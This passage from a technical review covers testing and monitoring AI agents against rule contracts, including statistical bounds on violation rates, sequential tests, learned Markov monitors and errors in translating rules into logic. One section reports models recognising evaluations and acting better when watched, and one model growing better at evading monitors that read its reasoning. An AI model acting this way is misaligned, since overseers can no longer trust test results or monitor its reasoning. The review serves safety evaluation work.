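The other methods' judges did worse. Reviewers confirmed 93 of IntellAgent's 200 alarms, 7 of τ²-bench's 28 and 16 of MANTRA's 281. MANTRA's figure may be partly due to its set-up. It has no simulated user and tells the agent not to ask for confirmation, so Quan and colleagues did not count a missing confirmation as a fault. They also reviewed these methods' runs only where a judge had raised an alarm, so the comparison leaves out violations that those judges missed and may overstate AgenTest's lead.

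Language-model judges have particular trouble with long lists of rules. In the artificial traces that Alamdari and colleagues used, accuracy fell as the number of constraints rose from 1 to 20, and also as each step contained more facts. The strongest models declined only on complex constraints, as they did when the distance between events grew. No phrasing of the constraint reliably helped. Asking about one rule at a time, as AgenTest's oracle does, is safer.

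An exact oracle can still be too narrow. Nakash and colleagues compared the agent's tool calls with a list of forbidden actions, which leaves little room for misjudgement. But they built the airline list from the actions their agent happened to take without a policy, so the test didn't count an attacked agent's violations of other rules.

### Models that recognise tests

The third threat is that an agent may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. The news site Transformer reported in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* that the model, released in 2025, showed such awareness about 13% of the time in one set of evaluations. When Anthropic, its developer, suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude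 models, so test recognition explained only part of the improvement. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its principles.

Newer models show more evaluation awareness. Transformer reported that mentions of being evaluated were much more common in the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, than in that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should weigh the results together with the findings on evaluation awareness.

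The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra but scored about the same on most alignment tests. Its scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour outside tests, since more of its good behaviour may be a response to being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Counting how often a model mentions a test is therefore an uncertain way to measure how often it recognises one, and a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

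Those evaluations concern alignment in general, not refund rules. Neither Quan and colleagues nor Nakash and colleagues measured whether their agents recognised the tests, although there were clues. The customers and their orders were artificial, and the benchmarks are public, so they may be in a newer model's training data. Quan and colleagues did remove one obvious clue. IntellAgent's simulated customer sometimes leaked its own reasoning into its messages, revealing the purpose of the conversation, and they excluded those conversations.

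If an agent recognises that it is being tested, this weakens a pass as evidence much more than a failure. An agent that pays an unapproved refund while it believes somebody is watching has still broken the clause. A failure is weaker evidence if the agent thinks the shop's database is fake and is less careful than it would be with real money. Such a run still refutes the claim that the agent never breaks the rule, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would behave with real customers.

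Testing a monitor on tool calls avoids the problem of test recognition, because testers can send forbidden calls straight to it without involving a model. When testing the agent itself, they can make tests harder to recognise by starting from real sessions and connecting the agent to copies of the tools. They can also compare violation rates in tests and live use. If the agent violates a clause in 1% of test sessions and 3% of similar live ones, and both samples are large, the tests underestimate the violation rate, whether or not recognition is the reason.

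## Estimating violation rates and detecting change over time

To compare an agent's violation rate in tests with its rate in live use, a team has to know how precise each figure is. A test run with no violations is the easiest result to misread.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose the refund agent completes n independent test sessions without a violation. Let p be its true violation rate, the share of all such sessions in which it would break the contract. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 300, a clean record would be practically impossible if p were 5%, but it would happen 74% of the time if p were 0.1%. Statisticians usually rule out any rate that would give the clean record a chance below 5%. The highest rate they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

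upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations a day at that rate, with 100,000 sessions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 990 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The 95% describes the testing method rather than any one agent. A team that tested many agents this way would set the bound below the true violation rate at most 5% of the time. One violation in 300 sessions raises the bound to about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% when there are none.

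The short formula applies only to a record with no violations. Bhardwaj uses Hoeffding's inequality, which covers any rate. Estimating conformance to within one percentage point with 95% confidence then requires ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²), or about 18,445 sessions. It requires so many because the inequality allows for rates near 50%, where results vary most.

### From steps to sessions

Developers sometimes measure reliability per step instead, which makes an agent look more reliable than it is over a whole session. If an agent has a 99% chance of obeying its contract at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without a violation is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. For 99% of 50-step sessions to be free of violations, the agent could violate its contract only about once in 5,000 steps.

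The same multiplication applies to agents that pass work to one another. Bhardwaj gives an example in which five agents each keep their contracts 95% of the time and each of the four handovers works 98% of the time, so the whole chain works about 71% of the time.

Steps in a session are seldom independent. An agent that has misread the refund limit may break the rule at every later step, so violations cluster in a few sessions and more sessions have none than the formula predicts. Counting the sessions that contain a violation is safer than calculating a session rate from a step rate.

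### When the bound fails

The 3/n bound assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble the sessions to come. An adversary breaks the second assumption. A phrase that tricks the agent might appear once in a million ordinary conversations, so 30,000 clean sessions would probably not include it. Once somebody posts the phrase online, it could appear in hundreds of conversations a day. The bound, though correct for ordinary customers, would not apply to these conversations.

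Repeating the same few tasks weakens the first assumption. Ten scripted conversations run 30 times each make 300 sessions, but they cover only ten situations. If the agent fails mainly in situations that the scripts leave out, more repetitions will not reveal those failures.

The model must also stay the same. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating language models with fewer labelled examples, requires the developer to finalise the model before drawing the test data. If a developer reads the failures, rewrites the prompt and runs the same test again, the new prompt has in effect been fitted to the test data, and the second result may understate the violation rate.

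A subtler problem arises when the shop keeps testing new batches until one has no violations. Suppose the agent's true violation rate is 1%. A single batch of 300 sessions has only a 4.9% chance of being clean, but the chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten is about 40%. The shop then reports the clean batch and an upper bound of 0.99% on the violation rate, although the agent has not improved. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) calls this kind of mistake p-hacking and links it to the many scientific findings that other researchers could not reproduce.

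### Tests that allow constant checking

A live agent produces new sessions all day, and nobody wants to wait for a preset number before looking at them. Some statistical tests stay valid however often someone looks. The hyperparameter survey explains one construction as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's violation rate is above 1%. After each session, the gambler's money changes by the factor

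1 + μ(0.01 − x)

where x is 1 if the session contained a violation and 0 if not, and μ is the size of the bet, chosen before the session. If the claim is true, the average factor is below 1, so the gambler should expect to lose. A theorem called Ville's inequality limits the gambler's luck: the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the money does reach $20, the shop can reject the claim with 95% confidence, even if it has checked after every session. Statisticians call such a running total an e-process.

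With μ = 1, each clean session adds 1% to the money, and 302 clean sessions in a row bring it to $20. A test of fixed size needs 299, so being able to look at any time adds only three sessions if there are no violations. A violation, however, wipes out 99% of the money. With μ = 0.5, the gambler needs 601 clean sessions to reach $20 but loses only about half the money on each violation, which takes about 137 further clean sessions to win back.

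Some methods of this kind are poorly suited to rare violations. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model's answers to a prompt violate a requirement, with a margin of error meant to hold after every sample. Its formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't take into account that violations are rare, so for 30,000 sessions without a violation it gives a margin of about 1 percentage point, roughly a hundred times the 3/n bound.

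Bhardwaj proposes certifying agents with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which adds up evidence after each session until it favours one of two hypotheses, for example that the agent's conformance is 90% or that it is 95%. With a 5% chance of error in each direction, a 95% conformant agent would need about 159 sessions on average. An ordinary fixed-size test between the same hypotheses needs about 290, so the sequential test reduces the number of sessions by roughly half. Bhardwaj calculates a reduction of 60 to 120 times, but the comparison is with the 18,445 sessions that Hoeffding's inequality requires for a harder task, estimating the conformance rate to within one percentage point. The certificate would also be a modest guarantee, since an agent with 95% conformance and 100,000 sessions a day breaks its contract in 5,000 of them.

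#### Detecting a rise

Betting in the other direction provides an alarm for a live agent. Suppose the agent's violation rate was 1% in tests and the shop wants to know if it rises to 3%. The gambler bets against the claim that the rate is still at most 1%. The gambler's money triples after each violation and shrinks by 2% after each clean session. If the rate never exceeds 1%, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If the rate is 3% from the start, the alarm goes off after about 250 sessions on average.

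A rise in the violation rate takes longer to detect if it comes late. During a thousand good sessions the gambler loses nearly everything, and it then takes about 700 sessions at the higher rate to get back to $1. The shop can avoid this by starting a new test every week, but each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, which could mean two or three false alarms a year.

All of these tests need an oracle, a person or program that judges whether each session contained a violation. If the oracle misses a fifth of violations, a measured rate of 1% corresponds to a true rate of 1.25%, and collecting more data will not correct the error.

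#### Sequential tests within one run

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, apply the same theory to the steps of a single agent run. A second program, the verifier, scores the run after each step, and the method decides whether the scores so far look more like those of runs that fail or of runs that succeed:

M = (probability of these scores in a failing run) / (probability of these scores in a successful run)

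If both probabilities were known exactly, stopping a run when M reaches 20 would wrongly stop at most 5% of successful runs. In practice, a simple classifier has to estimate M from a few hundred earlier runs with known outcomes. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out that the guarantee then holds only with high probability over the choice of those runs.

E-valuator therefore sets the threshold from data. It takes the highest value of M in each successful calibration run and picks a threshold that few of these values exceed. To be 95% sure that the false alarm rate is at most 5%, it needs at least 59 successful runs, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, the same calculation as for a clean test record. With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm.

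Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents, and it controlled false alarms and caught failing runs better than the alternatives they tried. On one dataset, stopping runs that looked likely to fail kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

The guarantee limits false alarms but not the number of failing runs that go undetected. A user can swap the two hypotheses to limit missed failures instead. "Success" here means a correct final answer, so to use the method for a contract, a user would have to label the calibration runs by whether they contained a violation. They would also have to collect new calibration runs whenever the agent changed.

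### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Sequential tests can show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but they offer no account of why it changes or what holds it in place. Bhardwaj tries to supply one. His contract is the tuple

C = (P, I, G, R)

The preconditions P apply to the start of a session, the invariants I to every state and the governance rules G to every action. Each invariant or governance rule is either hard, meaning that one violation breaks the contract, or soft, meaning that the agent may violate it briefly. The recovery steps R apply only to soft violations. The refund agent's $42 limit would have to be hard, since a corrective step cannot bring the money back, while a rule requiring a polite tone could be soft.

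An agent satisfies such a contract to the degree (p, δ, k) if two things are true of sessions that meet the preconditions:

- With probability at least p, the agent breaks no hard rule at any step.
- With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules satisfied falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

With p = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, at least 95% of sessions must be free of hard violations. In at least 95% of sessions, the agent must also recover within three steps whenever it falls below 90% on the soft rules.

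Recovery can make a large difference over a long session. Bhardwaj takes an agent that complies at each of 100 steps with probability 99%, which gives it a 36.6% chance of a clean session. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the chance that every violation gets repaired is at least

1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%

He concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay. The decay looks linear only because his bound adds the chances of failure instead of multiplying the chances of success. If steps are independent, as he assumes, the exact probability of success after 100 steps is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰, or 95.1%. It still decays exponentially, only more slowly, and would be 37% after 2,000 steps.

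#### The drift bound

Drift is the gradual change in an agent's behaviour over a session. Bhardwaj scores it from 0 to 1 by combining the share of rules violated with a measure of how far the agent's mix of actions has moved from a reference mix. The score D changes over time according to

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW

The first term, α, is a constant push away from the contract. The second, γD, is a pull back towards it, which gets stronger as drift increases. The last is random noise of strength σ. Physicists know this as the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, and its long-run behaviour follows from standard results. Drift settles around an average of

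D* = α/γ

and the chance of finding it more than η above that average is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

If α = 0.02 per turn, γ = 0.2 and σ = 0.02, drift averages 0.02/0.2 = 0.10 in the long run. The chance that it exceeds 0.20 at a given moment is at most exp(−0.2 × 0.1²/0.02²) = exp(−5), or 0.7%. Doubling the recovery strength γ to 0.4 would halve the average drift to 0.05.

The theorem is correct for the equation, but the equation assumes a force that pulls the score back in proportion to its distance, and anything subject to such a force will settle down. Bhardwaj's condition γ > α adds little, because it only makes the average score less than 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 by definition. Whether contracts pull a language model back in this way has to be tested empirically.

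#### What the 1,980 sessions showed

Bhardwaj ran 1,980 sessions in which models gave financial advice under a contract with 12 rules that GPT-4o-mini judged at every turn:

| Experiment | Sessions | Models |
|---|---|---|
| With a contract and without | 420 | 7 |
| The same over 12 turns instead of 6 | 240 | 4 |
| With an adversarial message at turn 3 | 720 | 4 |
| With parts of the contract removed | 600 | 4 |

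In the contract condition, the prompt contained the rules, and the software asked the model to revise a reply that broke a soft rule. In the baseline, the model saw no rules. In the main result, the software detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session with a contract and 0 to 0.3 without one. Bhardwaj calls this a "transparency effect", meaning that the contract reveals violations that would otherwise go unnoticed.

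Bhardwaj reports that he later replayed the baseline sessions through the same evaluator, and that the count of 0 to 0.3 comes from this replay. If no detector had run on the baseline, a count near zero would tell us nothing about the agents. Taken at face value, the counts mean that agents given the soft rules broke them far more often than agents that had never seen them.

A fault in the scoring seems more likely. GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 soft violations per six-turn session, with hardly any variation between sessions, and satisfied 83.1% of the soft rules. We would expect these figures if one of six soft rules failed on every turn regardless of what the model wrote. Recovery supposedly succeeded every time for this model, yet its violation count was the same with recovery switched off.

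The results on hard rules are easier to interpret. With the contract, the share of hard rules satisfied rose from 83.8% to 88.2% for Mistral Large 3 and from 91.4% to 94.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. The differences for the other five models were not significant. These percentages are averages over rules and turns, whereas the p in the definition applies to whole sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 still averaged 1.93 hard violations per session with the contract. GPT-5.2 had none in its 30 sessions with the contract in the first experiment, but that result is consistent with a violation rate of up to 9.5%, and the sessions covered only ten tasks, each run three times.

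The results of the adversarial experiment include hard compliance only for agents with a contract. Their compliance stayed at 91% or higher after the attack, but without the same figures for agents that had no contract, readers can't tell how much the contract contributed.

#### Whether anyone tested the drift model

Bhardwaj predicted that drift would level off with a contract and keep growing without one. He never tested the prediction for agents without a contract, because the software computed no drift score for them.

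The first half received little support. GPT-5.2's drift stayed near 0.083 for eight turns, then rose to 0.169 by turn 12, when the session ended. Fitting the equation to the four models' curves gave long-run averages of 0.26, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.50. The abstract gives a bound of 0.27, which matches the highest drift observed during the 12 turns, not the level at which drift would settle. The two values of exactly 0.50 may just be the upper limit that the fitting program allowed. For those two models, the fitted γ was 0.02 and 0.01, so drift would need 35 to 70 turns to get halfway to its long-run level, and 12-turn sessions are too short to show whether it levels off.

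The last experiment is the most direct test, because removing recovery should lower γ and so raise drift. Average drift stayed the same to three decimal places for all four models, as it did when Bhardwaj removed the hard or soft rules. Separate sessions with a language model would be very unlikely to agree so exactly, which suggests that the figures came from the same sessions scored in different ways. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that recovery limits drift. By default, Bhardwaj's software reports violations without attempting recovery, and the company using it must supply the corrective steps.

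### Learning a model of the agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and colleagues, 2025; originally called Pro2Guard) predicts violations from what an agent did in earlier runs. AgentSpec, which three of the same researchers also built, intervenes when an action is about to break a rule. ProbGuard tries to intervene earlier, when the agent is still obeying every rule but is likely to break one later.

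ProbGuard's main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment by whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of these true-or-false facts is a state. The software counts how often one state followed another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

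From the chain, the software calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Suppose that while the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, at each step it turns the stove off with probability 80%, stays put with 15% and walks out with 5%. Once out, it returns with probability 60% and otherwise stays away too long. Let u be the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen, and v the chance from outside:

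u = 0.15u + 0.05v
v = 0.6u + 0.4

The solution is u = 2.4% and v = 41%, so the probability of remaining safe drops from 97.6% to 59% when the robot walks out. If the threshold is 70%, ProbGuard intervenes at that moment, minutes before the violation. It can stop the agent or add a warning to the agent's prompt.

#### Warning times

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues measured warning times in seven simulated driving scenarios. The driving software, Apollo, combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model, so the results are evidence about the prediction method but not about language-model agents.

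| Required probability of staying safe | Time between warning and violation | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came from a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms give no information. The useful setting, which raised no false alarms, gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios.

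The household tests did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024:

| Response to a predicted violation | Required probability of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

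Warning the agent reduced unsafe runs by 65% (the figure Dantas and colleagues quote in their review) and preserved 80% of task completions. Stopping the agent was safer, but at the strictest setting it finished only one task in ten. This matches the experiments on blocked actions, where agents did better when the refusal was explained.

#### What the probabilities assume

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give a condition under which the calculated probability is, with 95% confidence, within ten percentage points of the true one. Meeting it takes between 185 and 1,016 recorded runs for the driving software and between 530 and 100,000 for the household robot, depending on the task. They used 30 runs in each case, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their results. They acknowledge this and present the experiments as a test of practical usefulness. Even with enough data, ten points is a wide margin.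 In their example, the agent's calculated probability of staying safe is 86% and the threshold is 90%, so the true probability could be above or below the threshold.

Small samples also bias the model, because the household version adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition to avoid treating rare events as impossible. If the agent was in some state only ten times and four next states are possible, a next state that never occurred still gets a probability of 1/14, or 7%. The monitor will overestimate the danger if that next state is unsafe.

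The Markov assumption can fail however much data there is. In the refund example, a state that records only "approved" looks the same after four refunds as it does before the first, so the model would give the same probability of a fifth refund in both cases. Adding the number of refunds to the state fixes this case, but someone has to realise that the number matters. The error bound covers mistakes in the counts but doesn't account for a poor choice of which facts the state records. The recorded runs also come from an agent that received no warnings, so the estimated probabilities no longer describe the agent once warnings change its behaviour.

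Alamdari and colleagues predict violations by sampling possible continuations instead of learning a chain. Their monitor can change the agent's input or replace its output before the violation occurs. In their experiments, this reduced violations and mostly preserved task performance.

#### Updating the model during use

ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and does not update it afterwards. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning during operation instead. Developers define the states and actions by hand, and the software updates the transition probabilities as the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. A program called Storm regularly recalculates quantities such as the probability that the agent will finish its task or the expected number of steps remaining.

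Koohestani's example is a program-repair agent that might search the code after 75% of its hypotheses and look for similar function calls after the other 25%. A very high expected number of steps could indicate that the agent is stuck in a loop. The paper describes a proof of concept and reports no measurements of accuracy, warning time or prevented failures.

Two details affect what such a system could guarantee. First, the *maximum* probability of success in a Markov decision process assumes that the agent makes the best choice at every point, so it is too optimistic as a forecast for a real agent. For a safety rule, the cautious figure is the maximum probability of a violation. Second, a simple average responds slowly to change. If the agent took a risky step in 5% of its first 1,000 opportunities and then in 20% of the next 100, the average would still be only 6.4%. To detect change quickly,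 the software has to give recent data more weight, which makes its estimates noisier.

### The loop of continuous checking

These methods fit together as a cycle:

1. **Test.** Before release, the shop runs representative tasks and all saved counterexamples on the exact version it plans to use, and calculates a bound for each important clause.
2. **Deploy.** It sends a small share of sessions to the new version, while the old version handles the rest and provides a comparison.
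3. **Monitor.** Every tool call passes through the monitor, which blocks violations of clauses it can enforce.
4. **Log.** The system records each proposed call, including the blocked ones, along with the versions of the model, prompt, tools and contract.
5. **Estimate.** A sequential test tracks the rate for each clause, and people read a random sample of sessions to find violations that the monitor cannot detect.
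6. **Re-test.** An alarm or a planned change sends the shop back to the first step.

The log should include blocked calls because a working monitor otherwise hides drift in the agent's behaviour. If the agent starts proposing forbidden refunds in 2% of sessions instead of 0.5%, and the monitor blocks them all, customers still receive none and conformance stays at 100%. But if one of the monitor's predicates misses one forbidden call in 50, four times as many will get through as before.

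The formulas can be used at several points in the cycle. Alamdari and colleagues use the same method to monitor an agent live and to audit old logs. The logs are also a source of new rules.

What the shop has to repeat depends on what changed:

| Change | Evidence that survives | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Proofs about the monitor, access rules and tools; tests that send calls straight to the monitor | Violation and completion rates, adversarial tests, calibration runs, learned Markov models |
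| Prompt | The same proofs and monitor tests | The same measurements, even after a small rewording |
| Tool | Proofs that do not use the changed tool's model | Proofs and predicates that do use it; measured rates, especially for tasks that call the tool |
| Rule | Proofs about unchanged clauses; the recorded traces, though not the old verdicts on them | Proofs that use the rule, the search for conflicts between clauses, completion rates with the monitor on |

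After a change of model, an old counterexample no longer shows that the agent breaks the rule, but it remains a good test case. An old clean record has no further use, because it describes a different agent. The new agent's record starts from zero, and in the betting test the gambler's money goes back to $1.

A new rule is easier to evaluate, because the shop can check it against recorded sessions straight away if the log contains the necessary facts. If the shop raises the refund limit from $42 to $50, it doesn't need to recheck those sessions, because every session that kept to the old limit also keeps to the new one, and a bound based on them still holds. If it lowers the limit to $30, it has to check the old refunds again. Either way, if the prompt mentions the limit, changing the rule also changes the prompt, and the agent may behave differently than it did under the old one.

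Some changes come without notice, such as when a provider updates a model without changing its name or a sale brings in customers with different requests. Running a fixed set of conversations every day can reveal a model update, and comparing the mix of requests from week to week can reveal a shift in what customers ask for. The sequential test on live sessions can detect either change, as long as it affects the violation rate.

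How often a shop changes its agent also limits how low a violation rate it can demonstrate. Suppose it has 2,000 sessions a week and rewrites its prompt every Monday. Even if no session contains a violation, it can only show that the current version's rate is below about 0.15%. To show a rate below 0.01%, it would have to leave the agent unchanged for 15 weeks.

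## Whether the formal contract says what its authors meant

A violation rate measures how often an agent breaches the formula that the monitor checks, and that formula may differ from the rule the shop intended. An agent can satisfy a faulty formula in every session, and proofs, monitors and tests would all give good results because they all check the agent against that formula.

### Three ways for a contract to go wrong

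Suppose the family from the travel contract also needs a flight. It tells the agency to book only hotels rated at least 7, and somebody translates this as

rating(h) ≥ 7 → may_book(h)

This formula permits good hotels but doesn't restrict bad ones. It mistranslates what the family meant, booked(h) → rating(h) ≥ 7, because it reverses the implication.

The second failure is a missing clause. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not require their dates and destinations to match. The agent could book a flight that lands on 10 June and a hotel for the nights of 3 to 5 June. Every call would come with a valid proof, the goal would hold, and the agency would collect its 300 EUR even though the trip would be useless.

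In the third case, the clauses are right but the model of a tool is wrong. Suppose the flight tool only holds a seat for 24 hours, but its model records a confirmed booking. The proof is valid for the model, but the family has no ticket when they arrive at the airport.

Each failure needs a different check. Comparing the formula with the family's sentence reveals the mistranslation but not the missing clause, because the family never mentioned dates either. Only evidence about the airline's system can reveal the faulty tool model.

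Formal reasoning can help with missing clauses up to a point. Ciliberto and colleagues express adequacy as an implication between a record s and the state of the world w:

(s correctly describes w) ∧ (s satisfies the clauses) → w is safe

If someone formally defines "safe" to require matching dates, an attempt to prove that the contract's clauses imply safety will fail and reveal that the clauses omit this requirement. But a person who forgot the dates in the clauses may also forget them in the definition, and no proof can show that the definition is complete.

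### How accurately models translate requirements

Language models are now the most common tool for turning English into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). The best-known measurement of their accuracy, however, uses planning problems instead of temporal logic. In *Planetarium* (2024), Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues had models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a standard input language for planning software. A PDDL problem lists the objects, the starting facts and the goal. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were syntactically valid and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% described the right task. Among models given extra training in this kind of translation, the best reached 34.2%.

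Judging whether a translation is right takes care, because different texts can describe the same problem. With two blocks, the goal "A is on B" is equivalent to "A is on B, B is on the table and nothing is on A", since the extra facts follow from the first. Zuo and colleagues first add every fact that must be true in all reachable goal states. They then draw each problem as a graph, with a node for each object and each fact, and lines connecting each fact to its objects in order. Two problems are equivalent if some renaming of the objects makes their graphs identical. Zuo and colleagues proved that this test is always correct.

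GPT-4o understood the tasks better than the 24.8% suggests. Many translations declared types for the objects although the supplied rules did not use types, and accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored this mistake. Dantas and colleagues nevertheless rely on the Planetarium figures in their review when they call specification the field's bottleneck.

Newer models do far better on the same benchmark. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave three models about 60 problems per test and up to two chances to repair a translation. They also tested problems that involve durations or quantities such as fuel. Each cell gives the result without and then with one worked example in the prompt:

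| Model | Planetarium: equivalent to the reference | Durations and quantities: accepted by the automatic checks | Durations and quantities: identical to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.7% / 41.7% | 50.0% / 73.3% | 0% / 6.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.2% / 98.3% | 98.3% / 96.7% | 6.7% / 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% / 100% | 93.3% / 100% | 25.0% / 21.7% |

The last column understates accuracy because a translation had to match the reference exactly, apart from object names. On Planetarium, GPT-5.5 passed this strict test 81.4% of the time without an example, although 93.2% of its translations were equivalent to the reference. The true accuracy on durations and quantities is therefore unknown. Rosa and colleagues found errors there, including missing starting values and missing or wrong quantities to optimise, and a budget clause depends on such details. Their English descriptions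 also follow the structure of PDDL closely, so a policy handbook would be harder to translate.

Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, had six models translate 15 requirements from real software documents into temporal logic, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The models were right on the first attempt between 63% (GPT-5 mini) and 83% (GPT-5.2) of the time. With five attempts, they produced at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but somebody would still have to identify which one was correct.

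Long requirements were not always the hardest. All the models correctly translated a complicated rule about retrying a failed connection, but only 17% of the formulas were right for a short rule that permits manual override except under two conditions, e and h. A typical wrong answer was

G((automatic ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X override_permitted)

When e is true, the left side of the arrow is false, so the formula holds whether or not the system permits an override. Enforcing the exception would require (e ∨ h) → ¬override_permitted. The mistranslated hotel rule has the same fault. Contracts often contain words like "only" and "except", so their authors should check every arrow that comes from such a word.

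Even a small error rate per clause matters for a whole contract. If each clause has an 83% chance of being right and errors are independent, a 20-clause contract has a 2.4% chance (0.83²⁰) of being entirely right. At 98% per clause, that chance is 67%.

A translator should also recognise when a requirement cannot become a formula. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals from eight planning domains, four of them standard in planning competitions and four resembling video games. More than half of the goals came from people with no experience of PDDL, and 45 goals could not be expressed with the available vocabulary. The models handled 92% to 96% of the goals correctly. They invented a formula for two to four of the 45 inexpressible goals, and an earlier prompt without a list of reasons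 for refusing produced many more invented formulas. In a contract, an invented formula can be worse than a refusal, because the shop would believe the clause protects it.

### Finding mistakes before signing

Software can reject some bad formulas without knowing what the author meant. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) tests whether at least one trace satisfies a formula and at least one violates it. A formula that fails either test cannot be a useful rule. Of the system's formulas, 86% passed both tests but only 28% were equivalent to the reference, so most of the formulas that passed were still not equivalent to it. The low accuracy is partly due to the translator, which builds on Flan-T5-XL, a model from 2022. In *LTLGuard* (2026), grammar constraints and relevant examples raised the accuracy of a small model, Mistral-7B, from 7% to 40%.

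#### Translating the formula back

The author can read a plain-language version of the formula and compare it with the original rule. This works only if the translator sees the formula alone, since a model that also sees the original rule may repeat what the author meant and hide the mistake. Quansah and Bonnah do part of the translation with fixed replacements, such as "always" for G and "if … then" for an arrow. The result is reliable but not always easy to judge. For example, the wrong override formula would read "always, if automatic control is active and neither condition holds, then in the next state an override is permitted". A busy reader might accept that sentence without noticing that it forbids nothing.

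In *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), one model turns the formula into a sentence, and another scores how well it matches the original in logical structure, order in time, time limits and overall meaning. Evidence from planning suggests caution about such judges. Rosa and colleagues manually reviewed 24 translations that a model had judged, and agreed with 13 of its verdicts. The judge had accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the 17 faithful ones. In one test, repairs based on the automatic checks and this judge's feedback reduced the share of translations that matched the reference from 66.7% to 56.7%. The judge was GPT-4.1-mini, and a stronger model may do better.

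#### Asking the author to choose

Some sentences have more than one reasonable translation. "Send a confirmation after a refund" could mean that the confirmation must be the next action, G(refund → X confirm), or that it must come at some point, G(refund → F confirm). A program can find the difference by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula but not the other, such as a refund, then a lookup, then a confirmation. The author only has to decide whether that trace is acceptable, which requires no knowledge of logic. Quansah and Bonnah run this kind of search to score translations, but it could also supply questions for the author.

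Formulas have to be compared by meaning, not wording. In Newcomb and Ochoa's tests, GPT-5.2 was the most accurate model, but only 37% of the pairs of formulas it wrote for the same requirement had the same structure. Several of the differing formulas were equivalent. A system that asked the author about every difference in form would waste a lot of their time.

#### Showing an unwanted outcome

To find missing clauses, Ciliberto and colleagues propose a "formalizer" agent that searches for outcomes that satisfy every clause and shows them to the parties. If the agent showed the family a trip with a flight in one week and a hotel in another, they would see at once that something was missing. People often find it easier to reject a bad example than to list every condition in advance. The agent still needs a way to choose which examples to show, since a contract may permit millions of acceptable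 trips. Ciliberto and colleagues have not tested the idea, so nobody knows how many missing clauses it would find.

A person can also go through the policy clause by clause, as He and colleagues did for Soteria. This catches rules the translator dropped, but not rules the policy itself omits. To find those, the reviewer needs another source, such as the rules AgenTest infers from general business knowledge.

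#### Checking the tool model

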